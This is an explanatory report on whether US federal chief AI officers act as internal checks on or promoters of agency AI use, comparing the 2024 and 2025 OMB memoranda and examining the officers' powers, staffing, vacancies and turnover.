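# Chief AI officers in government: internal checks or promoters of adoption?

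## What are designated AI officers, and what would count as constraint?

A chief AI officer (CAIO) is the official a government agency names to lead its use of artificial intelligence. The US federal government's scheme is the best documented. President Joe Biden first ordered agencies to name CAIOs in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At least 57 federal agencies had filled the post by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the post when it rewrote the rules in April 2025.

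The Biden and Trump administrations both made chief AI officers (CAIOs) responsible for promoting AI and for managing its risks. Under Biden, Shalanda Young directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required agencies to seize the opportunities of AI while managing its risks. Russell Vought, who runs OMB under President Donald Trump, replaced that memorandum a year later. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) required each agency to name a CAIO "to champion their agency's AI goals" and gave the same person the job of overseeing compliance with the rules on risk. These duties can conflict, and it is not obvious which takes priority in practice.

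These officers are "designated" in the sense that a rule obliges the agency to fill the post, even if its head would rather leave AI to the separate bureaus. The agency does not have to hire anyone, though. Vought's memorandum gave agency heads 60 days to "retain or designate" a CAIO, and they could give the title to a sitting chief information officer or chief data officer with significant expertise in AI. They must also notify OMB within 30 days when the holder changes or the post falls vacant. Designation therefore ensures that OMB knows who holds the post, but it does much less to ensure that the person has enough time and staff or is willing to object.

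### Why put the officer inside the agency?

The argument for having an insider oversee an agency's use of AI, rather than leaving it to an outside regulator, is mainly about timing and access. A regulator tends to learn of a system once it is running, often from a complaint, whereas an insider can see the proposal while it is still easy to change. Agencies also buy and build AI in many separate offices, so someone has to find out what they have before anyone can govern it.

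Margo Schlanger, a law professor who led the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security under President Barack Obama, developed a theory of such posts. In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014) argued that Congress often creates an office inside an agency to further a value that matters to legislators but is not central to the agency. The homeland security office is one example. Schlanger wrote in Democracy Journal that Congress required the department to tell the head of that office in advance about proposed policy changes and to include the office in discussions of new programmes. Congress also often gave the office more money than the department had requested. Even so, Schlanger wrote, such offices have influence over their agencies but no true authority. In the working-paper version, *Offices of Goodness* (2013), Schlanger warned against assuming that such offices will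 be effective. Unless the aim is "purely cosmetic", Schlanger argued, someone has to prepare each office's tools carefully and maintain its influence.

The theory only partly fits the CAIO. A civil rights office promotes one value that the agency's main business might otherwise push aside, while the CAIO has to promote both adoption and safety. Vought's memorandum reads as if OMB thought agencies were neglecting adoption at least as much as safety. It requires them to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation and to treat governance as a way to enable it. On that reading, the CAIO is still an official placed in the agency by an outsider, but one who pushes mostly for more AI.

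An insider also depends on the agency for salary, budget and information. Outside backing can offset that dependence, but US CAIOs have little of it. Vought noted that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so it gives people harmed by an agency's AI no legal claim. OMB, which receives the agencies' reports, is part of the same executive branch that wants faster adoption.

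### Three posts to compare

An OMB memorandum established the CAIO post. The CAIO's core task is to lead the agency's use of AI, which covers both promoting it and making sure the agency manages its risks. The CAIO is the agency head's senior adviser on AI and must report certain decisions to OMB.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO advises the organisation on data protection law, monitors its compliance, reports to the highest level of management, and deals directly with the supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces the law. The regulation protects the DPO's independence, and the job does not include promoting the use of personal data.

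A chief privacy officer (CPO) is the senior official for privacy in a US company or agency. No general federal law requires companies to have one, so most create the post by choice and decide whether the officer reports to the chief executive, the general counsel or someone lower down. Some agencies don't have that choice. The Homeland Security Act of 2002, for example, requires the Department of Homeland Security to have a privacy officer who reports directly to the secretary.

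### The rules behind the US post

Three kinds of federal rule bear on the CAIO, and they differ in how easily a new administration can undo them. A statute is a law that Congress passes, and only Congress can repeal it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch officials. The next president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. An OMB memorandum puts statutes and executive orders into practice, and agencies must follow it until OMB withdraws or replaces it. OMB may consult the public before issuing a memorandum. It published a draft of Young's memorandum on 1 November 2023, took comments until 5 December, and issued the final text on 28 March 2024 (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024).

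Young's memorandum is known as M-24-10 and Vought's as M-25-21. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind. The Advancing American AI Act required agencies to keep an AI use case inventory, a list of their AI uses that most of them must publish at least once a year. Vought instead cited two executive orders as the basis for the officer's post. A later OMB director could therefore probably change or abolish the post with a new memorandum, while the inventory requirement would remain until Congress changed the law.

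Both memoranda place extra duties on the "CFO Act agencies", the 24 largest federal agencies, which are listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act. Most of what is known about CAIOs concerns these agencies.

### The change of titles in 2026

Some designated AI officers no longer have "AI" in their title. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged.

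By October several agencies had renamed the post. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists chief SI officers at the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission, an acting one at the Department of Health and Human Services, and an acting chief data and super intelligence officer at NASA. The Department of Labor and the General Services Administration, among others, still had a chief AI officer. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that both terms still appeared on the websites of leading departments.

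The new title does not change the officer's powers. In the technology industry, Giella explained, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A chief SI officer's work may therefore include a program that sorts claim forms. The definition could still change, as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose new statutory language. "CAIO" here refers to holders of either title.

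### Tests of constraint and promotion

Nearly all job descriptions for AI officers mention both innovation and safeguards, so they cannot settle whether an officer restrains an agency. The test has to be what happens to particular uses of AI. An officer acts as an internal check when the officer's work leads the agency to do one of five things to a use it would otherwise have pursued. Suppose a benefits agency plans to buy software that scores claims for likely fraud.

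| Result | In the fraud-scoring case | Trace it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Use refused or ended | The agency drops the purchase, or switches the software off | A use that disappears from the inventory; after an early refusal, usually nothing |
| Use delayed | The launch waits six months for tests on real claims | Planned and actual launch dates, if the agency gives both |
| Use altered | The developer removes postcodes from the data | Successive versions of the impact assessment, the written study of a system's purpose and risks |
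| Use made subject to conditions | A caseworker must review each flagged claim before the agency stops a payment | The written terms of an approval |
| Use disclosed to outsiders | The agency publishes the use and informs claimants | The public inventory, or the notice itself |

The five results are not equally important. Disclosure alone leaves the software running, though it lets journalists, courts and legislators take up the matter. An officer who blocks a trivial chatbot has done less than one who changes how an agency cuts off benefits. A policy, committee or training course does not count as constraint under this test until it changes some use of AI.

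Promotion succeeds when the agency uses more AI than it otherwise would have, or uses it sooner. The benefits agency might buy the scoring software a year early because the CAIO found money for it, or extend it from one office to forty. A published strategy to promote AI, like a published policy to restrain it, is only an attempt unless it changes how the agency uses AI.

Officers can promote and constrain AI use at the same time, for example under M-25-21's provision on pilot programmes. Agencies must normally apply minimum practices, such as testing and an impact assessment, to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the CAIO certifies it, and people can opt in and out where possible, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.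 Suppose the CAIO of the benefits agency certifies a three-month trial of the scoring software in one office. The trial is smaller than its sponsors wanted, and claimants can decline to take part. Certifying it promotes adoption because staff get the software sooner than they otherwise would. The limits on the trial also count as constraint, provided that the sponsors would not have accepted them without the officer.

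Officers describe the two aims of promotion and constraint as connected. In May 2024 Axios interviewed Eric Hysen, then both chief information officer and chief AI officer at Homeland Security. Hysen talked about speeding up major AI efforts and listed three generative AI pilots, including one for training immigration officers. Hysen also called protecting civil liberties a priority, because if the department used AI in ways that alarmed the public, it might "lose our permission to be able to use those technologies". Restraint meant to protect adoption can still count as constraint, but the remark is not evidence of constraint until some use of AI changes as a result. The pilots are evidence of promotion only to the extent that Hysen was responsible for their existence or timing.

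### Why the effect is hard to measure

The most effective advice may be the least visible. If a CAIO informally tells a programme manager that the fraud software will never pass review, and the manager drops it, the software never enters an inventory and no document records the conversation. Schlanger called offices of this kind "nearly invisible in scholarship", and a contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggested that you probably have to have worked in one to see what they do. This is awkward for researchers because the people best placed to report such successes, the officers and their former staff, also have an interest in reporting them.

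Paper records have a different weakness, which is that their number can be hard to interpret. Waivers are an example. A waiver is a CAIO's written decision to excuse a particular use from one or more of the minimum practices, on the ground that compliance would raise overall risks or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. M-25-21 requires the agency to publish a summary of each waiver, so anyone can count them, but the reasons in the summaries are more informative than the total. An agency with ten waivers may have a lax officer who signs whatever arrives, or a scrupulous one who writes down every exception that other agencies make silently. An agency with none may have met every requirement, or it may have decided that few of its systems are high-impact and so had little to waive.

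Researchers also cannot observe how the same agency would have acted over the same months without the officer. They often compare organisations that have a post with organisations that lack one, but this mandate reached almost every agency at once, leaving almost no comparison group. OMB told Axios in May 2024 that all 24 CFO Act agencies had named a CAIO, along with dozens of smaller agencies. Vacancies offer a rough substitute, and GovCIO Media could not identify a current CAIO at several departments in October 2026. However, posts tend to fall empty during political upheaval, when much else in the agency is changing too.

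The officers and the rules they administer also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Vought gave agencies 365 days from April 2025 to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and ordered them to discontinue any use that did not comply. If an agency switched off a system in spring 2026, the cause may have been the deadline, the officer who enforced it, a budget cut, or a vendor that had stopped supporting the product. AI systems also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and agencies would have used more of them under almost any arrangement, so a longer inventory does not by itself show that a CAIO promoted adoption.

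Better evidence ties an officer to a particular decision. A dated objection followed by a change in the plan would do this, as would an account from someone who wanted the system and did not get it. The same standard applies to promotion, for which good evidence would be a record of a project that had stalled until the officer found the money or cleared the approval.

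## What does the US mandate require of chief AI officers?

To change what an agency does with AI, a CAIO needs some formal role in the decision. US CAIOs get that role from a short series of documents. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 gave them primary responsibility in their agencies for coordinating the use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks, according to Young's summary. Young's memorandum, M-24-10, set out the job in more detail in March 2024.

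Brookings pointed out that Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not undo what agencies had already done under it, and M-24-10 stayed in force. A new order, Executive Order 14179, started a review of the inherited rules and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (White House, 2025). M-25-21 followed on 3 April 2025. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, and both exempt the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

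### Two job descriptions

Young gave CAIOs 21 duties: ten under coordination, four under innovation, and seven under risk. The innovation duties already made the CAIO a promoter. They included finding good uses for AI, removing barriers to them, and "advocating within their agency and to the public" for the technology's benefits. The risk duties were more specific and included running a programme to identify and manage risks, conducting risk assessments where necessary, and working with other officials on controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

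Vought lists ten duties, and the first is to promote responsible AI innovation and adoption across the agency. Most of the risk work falls under one duty, which is to ensure that the agency has processes for high-impact AI. The CAIO must set up a way of deciding which uses are high-impact, track them centrally, monitor their performance, arrange independent review and oversee compliance. The drop from 21 duties to ten overstates the change, because Vought merged several of the old duties and kept the duty to oversee compliance in the same words. Vought removed the duties to conduct risk assessments and to build controls against non-compliant AI. The explicit duty to advocate for AI in public is also gone, but an officer whose first duty is to promote adoption has little need for it.

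| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | 21, under coordination, innovation and risk | Ten, starting with promotion |
| Weight of AI in the officer's job at CFO Act agencies | AI must be "a primary role", as distinct from data or IT in general | No such rule |
| Minimum rank at CFO Act agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | The same |
| Minimum rank elsewhere | GS-15 | GS-14 |
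| Who may find that a listed use is not high-impact | The CAIO alone | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO |
| Report of that finding to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt from the minimum practices if the CAIO certifies them |
| Waivers | The CAIO alone, on two grounds | The CAIO alone, on the same two grounds |
| Independent review | By the CAIO, an oversight board or a testing office | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
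| Acceptance of risk | No rule on who signs | Signature by an official at the "lowest appropriate level" |
| Governance board | Deputy secretary chairs, CAIO is vice-chair, at least two meetings a year | Same chair and vice-chair, no minimum number of meetings |

The "primary role" rule mattered because agencies could give the title to a sitting chief information officer. During the consultation on the 2024 text, some commenters asked that such double appointments be temporary, until agencies could set up separate AI offices. OMB declined, saying that agencies vary too much in size, mission and budget. The rule obliged a large agency to make AI a main part of the officer's work. Without the rule, such an agency can comply by adding the title to a job that is mostly about something else.

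The change in rank is smaller. The minimum grade for a CAIO at a small agency fell from GS-15, the top of the General Schedule pay scale that covers most federal office staff, to GS-14. That CAIO can now be junior to more of the people whose projects need scrutiny. But both memoranda require the officer to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or an equivalent.

The White House's *Fact Sheet*, which the trade publication MeriTalk dated to 7 April 2025, put the change more bluntly than the memorandum. It described CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Its next line said they would promote AI where the risk is lower and mitigate risks where the impact is higher. M-25-21 contains no such division, and its duty to promote AI covers the whole agency, though dividing the job by risk would be a reasonable way to reconcile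 promoting AI with overseeing compliance. The fact sheet isn't binding, and a cautious officer can still rely on the duty to oversee compliance. It may matter more when an agency head decides what sort of person to appoint.

### Who decides what is high-impact

Most of the CAIO's powers over risk depend on whether a use counts as high-impact, because the minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses. Both memoranda list purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including hiring, many kinds of policing and detecting fraud against government services. Agencies can rebut the presumption for a particular system.

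Under the Young memo, only the CAIO could find that an AI use was not high-impact. The CAIO had to write a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to send OMB the reasons and evidence. The Vought memo lets another official make the finding and notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO may reopen the finding at any time and conclude that the use is high-impact. The agency must still publish a summary of each finding and its justification.

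The power to reopen tightens control, because M-25-21 provides it only for bringing a use under the safeguards. But the overall arrangement is looser than it was in 2024. A listed system used to stay under the safeguards until the CAIO acted, and now it can leave them unless the CAIO acts. As a result, an officer who does nothing, whether from lack of time or to avoid a quarrel with a powerful bureau, now lets a project through instead of holding it up.

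The presumption also became narrower. Young applied it to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while Vought's memo, M-25-21, applies it to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. The 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI also used the phrase "principal basis", so a CAIO could have exempted a tool that was merely influential, but only by putting that decision in writing. Under M-25-21, an official can argue that the presumption never covered such a tool. Vought does warn that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

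Advice from other parts of government can make agencies less likely to find that a use of AI is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, told them that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, presented the advice as help for "overly cautious" agencies.

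Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, strongly influence who gets the job, and still not be subject to the safeguards. A CAIO who agreed could reopen the finding, but would have to contradict the government's personnel office.

### Pilots and waivers

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Langevin (2026) compared the two memoranda and identified the exemption for pilots as new. Young's earlier memorandum encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stages of testing, but it exempted AI from the minimum practices only when an agency was evaluating a possible purchase or running controlled tests. Under M-25-21, a certified pilot can involve real claimants or patients before the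 agency has finished those practices.

Certifying a pilot loosens the ordinary rules that would otherwise apply to it. M-25-21 sets no maximum length or number of participants for a pilot, so the officer has wide discretion. The agency must track certifications centrally, but the memo does not require it to publish them or send them to OMB. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell a careful officer from one who certifies every request.

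The waiver rules changed much less than some commentary suggests. Both memoranda require a written risk assessment and allow waivers on the same two grounds, higher overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The second ground is worded the same in both, although Langevin called it broader than the one under Biden. Young had already required a public summary of each waiver and its justification, although Brookings treated public disclosure as new in 2025. OMB added the summaries, along with a yearly certification that each waiver was still valid, in response to commenters on the 2024 draft who worried that CAIOs would have too much discretion.

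M-25-21 keeps all of this. The CAIO must report a waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, and must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly. OMB does not approve waivers in advance, so it can exercise control only afterwards, by reading the reports and objecting.

Each waiver loosens control over one system, but the power to refuse or revoke waivers is also the CAIO's strongest means of control, because M-25-21 forbids the officer to delegate the decision downwards. A programme that cannot meet a requirement must get a waiver from the CAIO or do without the system. Agencies can add a second check. At the General Services Administration, Langevin reported, waiver requests go to both the CAIO and a board that includes senior leaders from across the agency.

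### Review, risk acceptance and the board

Young required an independent evaluation by the CAIO, an oversight board or another office that already did testing, to make sure the system worked and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Vought instead has the CAIO set up a process in which someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who will accept the risk.

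A review of this kind strengthens control slightly because it puts objections in writing, so the official who signs cannot easily claim later not to have known about them. But the reviewer cannot block the system, and M-25-21 does not require the official to answer the comments.

Officials accept the risk of an AI use by signing its impact assessment. Vought tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials do this at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who answer for the mission outcome. In practice that will often be the manager who wanted the system. There is a decent argument for this, since the manager knows the programme, will take the blame if it fails, and can decide faster than a central officer with hundreds of systems to consider. The White House likewise promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government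 IT, without new layers of approval.

The problem is that the manager who makes the final judgement on a risky system also gets the credit for any savings and may have promised a launch date. Giving that judgement to someone other than the CAIO probably weakens the CAIO's control more than any other change in M-25-21. The word "appropriate" still lets an agency keep the decision at a higher level or give it to the CAIO.

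Each CFO Act agency must also have an AI governance board, with officials from law, privacy, civil rights, budget, cybersecurity and other fields. As vice-chair, the CAIO can seek support from the lawyers and privacy staff and raise objections with the chair, the deputy secretary, who can overrule a bureau. Neither memorandum gives the vice-chair a veto or lists the uses that a board must approve, so whether the board tightens or loosens control depends mostly on its chair. Young also asked agencies to consider including the inspector general's office, which investigates waste and misconduct within its agency. Vought dropped that suggestion and the minimum number of meetings, so a board that rarely meets can still comply.

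### The fraud-scoring tool, step by step

In the earlier example, a benefits agency wants software to score claims for likely fraud. Suppose its fraud office has found a vendor that promises large savings, but the CAIO has doubts.

| Step under M-25-21 | Who decides | What the CAIO can do |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud office asks for money to buy the tool | The agency head and budget officials | Advise against it, but not veto it |
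| The office argues that a caseworker checks every flag, so the tool is not high-impact | An appropriate official, perhaps in the same office | Reopen the finding and impose the minimum practices |
| The office asks to begin with a three-month trial on real claims | The CAIO | Refuse to certify it, so that the tool must meet the practices first |
| The office asks to skip testing because the vendor won't share its data | The CAIO | Refuse the waiver; the office must then test by other means, such as feeding in sample claims |
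| A reviewer warns that the tool flags many honest claimants | The official who accepts the risk | Take the warning to the deputy secretary, but not withhold the signature |
| After launch, the office stops monitoring the tool | The agency, which must then stop using it; M-25-21 does not specify who gives the order | Revoke any waiver, and press the agency to stop |

The CAIO's firm powers are over exceptions to the rules, so the officer can refuse the trial and the waiver outright. The CAIO can also reopen the finding, which does not stop the tool but forces the fraud office to do work that might reveal a reason to stop. Suppose instead that the office seeks no exceptions. It accepts that the tool is high-impact, tests it, writes the assessment, listens to the reviewer and gets the responsible manager's signature. Nothing in M-25-21 then lets the CAIO prevent the launch, even if the CAIO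 thinks the reviewer was right.

The CAIO would have had somewhat more power in 2024. Only the CAIO could have decided that the tool was not rights-impacting, and the agency could have assigned the CAIO the independent evaluation. Young also gave CAIOs another chance to hold a system back by having them help other officials evaluate its authorisation to operate, the security approval a government IT system needs before it can run.

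There were also more protections to enforce under Young. Young required agencies to test a tool like this for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and to tell people when it led to a decision against them. Vought requires the assessment to document possible effects on civil rights and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination, and gives people access to human review and appeal "when appropriate". Langevin describes this as a change from preventing discrimination in advance to offering remedies afterwards, which seems about right for claimants. Young's protections were limited here too, because agencies did not have to let people opt out of AI used solely to detect fraud.

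### Continuity or reorientation?

Brookings saw continuity in the 2025 memorandum because the CAIOs, governance boards, inventories, minimum practices and waivers all survived a change of party. It expected agencies' earlier spending on AI governance to keep its value. Langevin thought the memorandum changed direction by giving agencies more discretion so that they could adopt AI faster, and expected agencies with little money or technical staff to struggle to build their own safeguards.

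Brookings is right about which institutions exist. But an officer's ability to restrain an agency depends more on who makes each decision, and the evidence on that better supports the view that the role has been reoriented, although the wording on waivers does not. The CAIO has lost exclusive control over findings that a use is not high-impact, and programme officials can formally accept the risks of their own systems. The CAIO's one clearly new power is to exempt pilots. The fact sheet's language about advocacy is weaker evidence of a change, since Biden's CAIOs also had a duty to advocate.

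The simpler scheme may restrain agencies more in practice, though only their conduct could confirm this. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* quotes an analyst who expected the single high-impact category to be "significantly easier" for agencies, which now have one determination to make. Staff may ignore a rule they cannot follow, so a short list of safeguards that agencies apply could protect people better than a long one that they ignore.

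### What protects the officer and the post

Neither memorandum gives the CAIO a fixed term, protection from dismissal or freedom from instructions. The agency head chooses the officer and can replace them. If the CAIO of the benefits agency refused to certify the trial, the agency head could order the officer to reconsider or give the title to someone more willing to certify it. A career official who lost the title might keep a government job, but the trial would go ahead. The memoranda make the CAIO the agency head's senior adviser on AI, which guarantees the officer a hearing, but they do not specify whom the officer reports to, so it need not be the agency head.

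The rules that the CAIO administers are binding but carry no fixed penalty, so a CAIO cannot tell colleagues what the consequences of breaking them would be. One commenter on the 2024 draft doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB replied that it could, citing the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act and its older authority over how agencies manage information. Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB said that it had several ways to oversee agencies and declined to commit to that one in advance.

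Later documents have not changed this arrangement. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the contract terms for agencies' purchases of large language models, and it expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. OPM was still applying the categories of M-25-21 in August 2026.

Congress could make the post harder to abolish by putting it in a statute. Senators Gary Peters and John Cornyn proposed this in July 2023, three months before Biden's order, in the Artificial Intelligence Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act, or AI LEAD Act. Their bill would have created a council of CAIOs and required every agency to have a CAIO. A Senate committee approved it, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. The AI LEAD Act that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025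 is an unrelated bill about liability for harmful AI products. To also protect CAIOs from dismissal by an unhappy agency head, Congress would have to add a fixed term or limits on removal to a statute like the 2023 bill.

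## Who holds the US posts, and with what resources?

A CAIO who can refuse a waiver also needs time to read the request and staff to check its claims. The best early evidence on whether CAIOs had either comes from *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), from two Stanford University groups, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The researchers looked for the CAIO of each of 266 federal agencies and bureaus, using public information up to 20 October 2024. They searched each agency's AI web page, the government's AI.gov site and the wider web. They also read budget requests and compliance plans, and cited anonymous interviews with six CAIOs.

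### The first officers

Wang and colleagues found a publicly named CAIO at 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30%. That figure understates compliance, because many of the 266 are bureaus inside larger departments, and it was unclear whether each needed its own officer. All 24 CFO Act agencies had named one, as had 76% of the agencies that are not part of another agency. Some agencies may also have told OMB who their officer was without telling the public.

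Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) were dual-hatted, meaning they also held another post. At least 23 were chief information officers (CIOs), 12 were chief data officers and five were chief technology officers, and some held more than one of these titles. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, the computer science professor Jonathan Mayer. Of the 80, 45 had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those appeared to have worked mainly on AI. One interviewee thought there was too little knowledge of AI even within the council where CAIOs from different agencies meet. An officer who can't assess a vendor's accuracy claims has to rely on someone who can, who may be on the team that wants the system.

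The interviewed officers had mixed views about combining the AI post with another job. Several said they had faced tight deadlines without the money or headcount for a separate executive. One said agencies might resist adding another top-level post, and that an insider could draw on existing relationships. Another thought a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post. One of them said questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the media added to the workload.

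Wang and colleagues concluded from the interviews that short deadlines and a narrow focus on the risk rules could feed "a culture of compliance theater". They worried mostly that formal compliance would displace leadership on innovation. It could also displace restraint, since an officer busy writing a compliance plan has less time to examine a risky system. The study cannot show whether either happened, because it measured whether agencies had filled posts and published plans, not whether officers changed how agencies used AI.

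### Money and staff

Wang and colleagues found that 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their fiscal year 2025 budget requests to Congress, but only 18 explicitly asked for money for the CAIO and 20 for staff to support the officer. Outside the Pentagon, the average request for a CAIO's office was about $270,000, and the staffing requests ranged from one to nine full-time positions per agency. The Department of Transportation asked for a little over $500,000, including four positions. At that cost per position, the average request would pay for about two people. The Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement in its compliance plan.

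The Pentagon requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, about 1,600 times the average elsewhere. Of this, $386 million was for the office's mission and $49 million for its staff. But the office opened in June 2022, nearly two years before Young's memorandum, and its head received the CAIO title later. The request shows that the Pentagon's officer ran a large technology organisation, but it does not show how much of the money would go to checking AI.

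All these figures are requests, and Congress may have granted less. Most agencies also prepared them before OMB issued the final memorandum in late March 2024, so some may not have known what the job would involve. But a CAIO who also holds another post can often borrow staff from that office, and a request for the CAIO would not include that help.

Agencies then lost many of the people whom a CAIO might have borrowed. The Biden administration had recruited at least 200 specialists in AI and related fields, according to Langevin. About a quarter of federal AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, which covers the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting drive. Many of the new hires were therefore still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when mass job cuts began in February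 2025. The cuts also hit 18F, a digital services team at the General Services Administration, and the AI Corps at Homeland Security. By March 2026, Langevin wrote, some CAIOs were career officials with dedicated staff, while others filled the post temporarily or alongside another job, with little support. OMB had set no minimum for the support an agency must give its CAIO.

### Vacancies and turnover

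GovCIO Media updated its list of federal AI leaders on 19 October 2026. Excluding the White House, the list covers 25 agencies, 21 of them CFO Act agencies.

| Status of the post on 19 October 2026 | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officer named, not described as acting | Agriculture, Commerce, War (the Pentagon), Education, Labor, Treasury, Food and Drug Administration, General Services Administration, Federal Trade Commission, Environmental Protection Agency | 10 |
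| Acting officer | Health and Human Services, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management | 7 |
| Officer unknown | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 6 |
| Officer unclear | Interior | 1 |
| No officer listed ("N/A") | National Archives | 1 |

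Even the count of acting officers is probably too high, because the one at the Office of Personnel Management has a different job title on LinkedIn. A post listed as "unknown" may still be filled. Antoine McCord, who was both CIO and CAIO at Homeland Security, left in August 2026. Kyle Schutt became acting CIO, but GovCIO Media could not tell whether Schutt had also taken over the AI post. OMB should know, since agencies must report such changes, but an outsider with a complaint about one of the department's systems might not know whom to contact.

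The Stanford search found a CAIO at every CFO Act agency. Two years later, GovCIO Media could not name one at five of the 21 agencies on its list. The trade publication's roster is less thorough than the Stanford search, which may explain part of the decline, though one would expect a department's senior AI official to be easy to find.

Many chief AI officers still hold a second post. Of the 17 officers in the first two rows of the table, four were also CIO or acting CIO, at Commerce, Health and Human Services, Labor and the Federal Trade Commission. Six more were also chief data or technology officers. The 24% who were CIOs is close to the 29% that Wang and colleagues found among their 80 officers. The share would be 32% if the new CIOs at Homeland Security and Housing had also taken over the AI title.

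Many officers leave quickly. Some departures followed the change of president. The officers at State, Justice and the cybersecurity agency all left in early 2025, the cybersecurity agency's after only six months. But turnover continued under the same president in 2026. The National Science Foundation's acting officer left in January after nine months, and the officers at the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and Homeland Security left between June and August. In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* listed eight chief AI officers who held more than one post. Three of them had left the AI post by 19 October. A few officers have lasted much longer, including Christopher Alvares at Agriculture and Zach Whitman at the General Services Administration, who both took the job in 2023.

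Short tenures probably make chief AI officers weaker checks. A new officer inherits pilots and waivers that someone else approved, and an acting officer who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to quarrel with the deputy secretary. The National Science Foundation lost its acting officer three months before the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. Turnover can also hurt adoption, since a project may stall when its sponsor leaves.

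### The two councils

In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a June 2026 Brookings study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza compared the CAIO councils under Biden and Trump. They described Biden's approach as "governance-led adoption", in which agencies expanded their use of AI through inventories, reviews and safeguards. They called Trump's approach "adoption-led governance", which keeps a framework of rules but arranges it to remove obstacles and speed up deployment. They expected CAIOs under Trump to be judged mainly on whether they get systems working, and lawyers and oversight officials to have less influence over the pace of deployment.

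The contrast fits the memoranda and the White House's description of CAIOs as AI advocates. But Denford and colleagues also drew on much weaker evidence, the backgrounds of council members. They reported that 89% of Trump's council came from a previous government job, compared with 19% of Biden's, and inferred that Biden's council was meant to generate ideas and Trump's to apply them.

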